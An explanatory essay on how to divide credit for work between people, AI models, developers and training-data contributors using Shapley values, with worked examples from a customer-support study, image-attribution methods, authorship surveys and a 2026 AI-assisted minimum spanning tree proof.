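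"Alone" also needs a definition. A chatbot produces nothing until someone types a prompt, so testing the model alone means testing it with a prompt that somebody else wrote. If the analyst's best idea was to ask how new railway stations affect rents, and the researcher includes that question in the prompt, the model will get credit for the idea. "Without AI" is unclear too, because the analyst might have a search engine, helpful colleagues or last year's chatbot. The new model may add very little compared with last year's chatbot.

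The right baseline depends on the decision. A client deciding whether to hire the analyst should look at what the model would produce with the client's own prompt. A firm deciding whether to renew its subscription should look at what its analysts would produce with the next best tool.

Comparing finished reports can also miss how the work developed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* examines 638 records of real collaborations between people and language models. It breaks each person's goal into requirements, then traces who proposed or influenced each one during the conversation. This can reveal, for example, that a chatbot picked the districts to compare and decided what counted as an affordable rent, even though the analyst who chose the topic feels that the whole report was theirs.

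### Experienced agents behind a novice's gains

The best-known workplace study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025). A software company gave its customer-support agents a chat assistant in stages, so the paper could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents could use, change or ignore.

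Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. With the assistant, agents with two months in the job did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six.

This is strong evidence about what the assistant added, but it doesn't determine the novices' share, because the assistant never handled customers by itself. For example, a novice might produce 100 alone and 130 with the assistant. The novice's Shapley value would be 115 if the assistant could produce nothing alone, but 70 if it could produce 90 alone, even though the novice's work and the measured gain are the same in both cases.

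Much of the novices' extra 30 probably came from know-how that experienced colleagues had worked out with earlier customers. The developer had trained the assistant on past support conversations, using information about which ones had ended well and which agents were top performers. Once agents had the assistant, the less skilled ones began to write more like the highly skilled ones.

Nobody measured how much. But suppose an assistant trained without the top agents' conversations would have raised a novice's output only to 110, and that neither the assistant nor the conversations could produce anything without a novice. The Shapley value would divide the extra 30 like this:

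| Contributor | Share of the extra 30 |
|---|---|
| Novice | 11.7 |
| Developer of the assistant | 11.7 |
| Top agents whose conversations trained it | 6.7 |

Top agents get none of this credit in ordinary performance figures. The novice gets credit for the whole 30 in a record of problems resolved, and the assistant gets it in a study of the assistant. The top agents' own figures barely change, so comparing their work with and without AI would suggest that they had little to do with its success. In a company where bonuses depend on outperforming colleagues, they could even lose money because their old conversations helped their colleagues improve.

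Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ask whether companies should pay workers for data like this. The company could fairly reply that the agents' wages already covered the conversations if the agents knew how it would use them, but a wage agreed before the assistant existed could hardly have included a price for training it. Yicai's *AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Economic Growth, Jobs and Wealth Creation* reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's related concern that technologies which only automate existing tasks turn skilled workers' unwritten knowledge into a product and may reduce labour's share of income.

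Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found signs that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was unavailable. Testing a novice without the assistant after a few months of use therefore measures someone who has already absorbed some of the top agents' methods, so the test understates the assistant's contribution.

### Two ways to credit a generated picture

Researchers have tried to quantify human effort directly in image generation. *AME*, published in June 2026, divides credit among training images, models, prompts and "builder effort". Builder effort covers adjusting settings, improving prompts, deciding how to merge models, repeating the process and selecting the best results.

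One test covered a stage in which a builder merged three image models. One model had learned one man's face, another a clay-animation style and the third an ancient style. The final picture showed almost no trace of clay animation. A hundred volunteers interested in AI and art saw the picture and examples of each source's output, and their average ratings served as the reference.

| Contributor | Shapley value | *AME* | 100 raters |
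|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| Clay-animation model | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Ancient-style model | 0.234 | 0.251 | 0.270 |
| Builder effort | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.620 |

All three methods give more than 60% of the credit to effort, but that effort went into building a model. The figure therefore can't be used to work out what share of a picture's price someone deserves for typing one sentence into a finished image generator.

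The builder's share may be large largely because the calculation treats the builder as indispensable, as with the developer and the four artists. When three models are useless until someone merges them, the builder gets 50% of the credit if each model adds a fixed amount, and 75% if any one model would do as well as all three. The measured 63% falls between the two. It would not change with the time spent merging, provided the resulting pictures were the same.

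The close match with the raters is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose *AME*'s settings to agree with human ratings and tried the alternatives on this same picture. With the chosen settings, the penalty on small coalitions divides the credit a weak contributor gets from them by 101. The researchers chose a second penalty, on contributions made several stages before the final picture, in the same way. A better test would fix both penalties first and then use new pictures and new raters.

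But the tuning doesn't explain the result for effort, where the ordinary Shapley value, which has no penalties, is closer to the ratings than *AME* is. The improvement came from the other three contributors, chiefly the clay-animation model, and cut the total gap between the calculation and the ratings from about 0.10 to 0.05.

Even perfect agreement with these volunteers would show only that the formula predicts their judgments. *AME* acknowledges that no objective gold standard exists. If the volunteers overlooked the photographers whose pictures were used to train the underlying model, a formula that matched their judgments would leave those photographers out too.

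An earlier scheme, in *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI*, leaves out the person using the model. Glinsky and Sokolsky (2024) begin by asking how to divide a $1 picture sale among the model's developer, the person who wrote the prompt, the site that sold the picture and the artists, but their calculation includes only the artists and the image model, Stable Diffusion. It compares the finished picture with the artists' most similar works and with pictures the model makes when the prompt doesn't name the artists.

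For the prompt "a woman, by Alena Aenami", the artist received 74% of the reward and the model 26%. For a blend of two artists' styles, the artists received 51.1% and 42.8%, and the model 6.2%. Glinsky and Sokolsky warn that their results often favor the model, because the similarity software responds more to a picture's subject than to its style. When they asked for a burger in the styles of two artists who had apparently never painted one, the model received most of the reward.

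They consider this appropriate because they want to reward the model for applying a style to a new subject. But the person who typed the prompt thought of combining those artists with a burger. Because the calculation doesn't include that person as a player, it credits the idea to Stable Diffusion, and so to its developer.

The person's choices also affect how much each artist is paid, even though the calculation gives the person no credit. When Glinsky and Sokolsky reversed the order of two artists' names in a prompt, the artist now named first received a larger share.

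### How people divide credit with an AI

Experiments suggest a reason to be careful about using human ratings as a standard. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 office-based knowledge workers. Each imagined writing a text for a large technology company with a partner. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to be an AI system or a human colleague, and the text to be academic, professional or technical. Participants then rated how much credit the partner should get for different kinds and amounts of help, and for help the partner offered without being asked.

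Participants consistently gave the AI less credit than the colleague for an equivalent contribution, which conflicts with the symmetry axiom. They may have had good reasons. Some cited personal values, and a colleague, unlike a chatbot, gives up time to help. But in that case their ratings partly reflect what they think each partner deserves, and a method tuned to those ratings will not measure contribution alone.

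Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 people about a writer who gets a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. Participants gave the writer less authorship the more help the writer had, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI had helped. But they gave a human helper more authorship than an AI that had helped just as much.

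These answers leave some credit unassigned. If people rate the writer's contribution at 60 in both cases, a human helper's at 40 and an AI helper's at 20, the ratings for the writer and the AI add up to only 80. Ratings of authorship don't have to add up to 100, but shares of a royalty do, so someone turning the ratings into payments would have to decide whether the missing 20 goes to the writer, the developer or the people whose novels trained the model.

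People's behavior also differs from their ratings. In a study by Draxler and colleagues (2024), discussed by He and colleagues, participants wrote postcards to a friend. They did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text, but they were less likely to mention help from an AI than help from another person. In the two experiments, 43.3% and 61.5% thought that people should have to disclose the AI's help. Other researchers found that writing a longer prompt makes people feel more ownership of the result. A longer prompt may well improve a report, but people could feel more ownership even if the extra words didn't change the result.

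Counting actions isn't a reliable alternative. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes Roop, an experimental tool that links each human or AI edit to the part of an image it changed, and cautions against reading activity directly as authorship or credit. The same goes for text. An analyst might make fifty small corrections to a chatbot's draft, while a colleague sends it back with one sentence pointing out that it uses asking rents instead of actual rents. The colleague's comment could easily be worth more than the fifty corrections.

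### A proof with main ideas from AI

A mathematical result from November 2026 makes the question unusually clear because Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song described who did what to produce it. Their paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree. Given a set of towns and the price of a cable between each pair, this is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. The method needs no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible cables. Earlier methods without random choices had come extremely close to that speed but had not reached it.

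Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers who said the main ideas in their argument were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Value the finished, verified result at 100. What the researchers would have achieved without AI is probably close to zero, because the problem had been open for decades. Aaronson, a computer scientist, mentions that his wife had spent about two years on it. Their share therefore depends on what would have happened if they had not taken part. The middle column is invented:

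| Without Khanna, Putterman and Song | Remaining value | What they add to the model | Their Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks the model | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Someone obtains the proof, but nobody checks it | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Another team obtains and checks it a month later | 95 | 5 | 2.5 |

The first row gives them half the credit just for being necessary, which seems too generous given their own account. The third gives them almost nothing, because other experts could have used the same model. That seems too harsh, since somebody had to do the checking and they did it. By the third row's reasoning, few scientists would deserve much credit for a discovery that a rival was about to make.

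Replaceability matters for developers as well. According to Aaronson, on the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, an important conjecture about which calculations are inherently hard. Later that day, OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound. AI was apparently essential to getting the result when it came, but very little would have been lost if either developer had not existed, because the other's proof would still have appeared that day.

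The spanning-tree result also relied on people who took no part in it. According to *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026), Khanna and his co-authors proved a lower bound on the number of comparisons between edge weights that the task requires. The headline result, a lower bound on running time, depends on both this bound and an earlier theorem by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran. If the researchers, the model and the earlier theorem were all necessary, the Shapley value would give each a third of the credit.

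Others built on the paper almost immediately. It showed that the number of comparisons is at most a fixed multiple of the number of possible cables. A researcher named Eriksson soon reported that a multiple of 944 is enough, and before the end of November Zadeh had reduced it to less than 5.824, partly by adapting a technique from the paper. The original result was still gaining value while people were deciding whom to credit for it.

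*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes giving an AI system substantive credit if it produced the essential idea or decisive proof and the discovery would probably not have occurred without it. According to the authors, 6.2 Astra meets this test. But Pettie and Ramachandran could meet most of it too, so the test identifies important contributors without dividing credit among them.

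*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which offers guidance for information theory researchers, draws a more useful distinction between where an argument came from and who checked it. When people verify an AI-generated lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof), they make the theorem more reliable, but the lemma still came from the AI. A mostly human proof that relies on an unchecked AI lemma can't receive the highest grade for verification. By this standard, Khanna, Putterman and Song deserve full credit for checking the argument and very little for inventing it, which a single percentage couldn't convey.

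People may also come to do less of the checking. Aaronson notes that the VP≠VNP proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Software can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about.

Choosing the question can matter more than either, but the spanning-tree problem was already famous, so picking it added little. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026), a paper about how neural networks learn, describes a more even collaboration. Its authors chose and refined the questions, guided the exploration, reviewed what the proposed statements meant and largely rewrote the main proof ideas by hand. They add that the underlying ideas are still not exclusively human, because AI contributed substantially to finding them. Testing the authors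 alone and the models alone could not easily separate their contributions, because the ideas had passed back and forth between them for three months.

The spanning-tree paper lists only people as authors. Academic publishers generally refuse to list AI systems, and He and colleagues quote *Nature*'s explanation that authors are accountable for their work, which a language model cannot be. The three researchers would have had to answer for any error in the proof, which is a good reason to name them on the paper even if their Shapley value is 2.5.

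### Developers' claims on users' results

If a model supplies most of a discovery, its developer might want more than a subscription fee. OpenAI's published policies have mostly favored users instead. Its 2024 terms of use assigned to users any rights the company had in what its models produced for them. He et al. also cite an OpenAI policy under which people who write with its models publish the work under their own name or their company's and disclose the AI's role.

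The company has since shown interest in other arrangements. In January 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that as AI moves into areas such as drug discovery, the company would use licensing, intellectual-property agreements and prices tied to outcomes to share in the value AI creates. She was describing future business with customers and did not claim a right to discoveries users had already made.

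A laboratory that pays €100,000 a year for a model and uses it to find a drug earning €1 billion would owe €20 million under a 2% royalty. The laboratory might still prefer the royalty if it came with a much lower fee, since it would pay little when a project failed. Such a contract can be a reasonable way to share risk, regardless of who contributed most to the drug.

Competition limits what a developer can demand. If two companies' models could both find the drug, the laboratory can refuse to pay one company a royalty and use the other's model. A developer could probably insist on a large share only while its model was clearly better than its competitors', or after a laboratory had built its work around that model and would find it expensive to switch.

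A developer could also defend the royalty by arguing that its model contributed to the discovery. The developer would then find it harder to refuse a share to the people whose work contributed to the model. In the spanning-tree case, if OpenAI claimed a share of the result on that basis, Pettie and Ramachandran could make the same claim.
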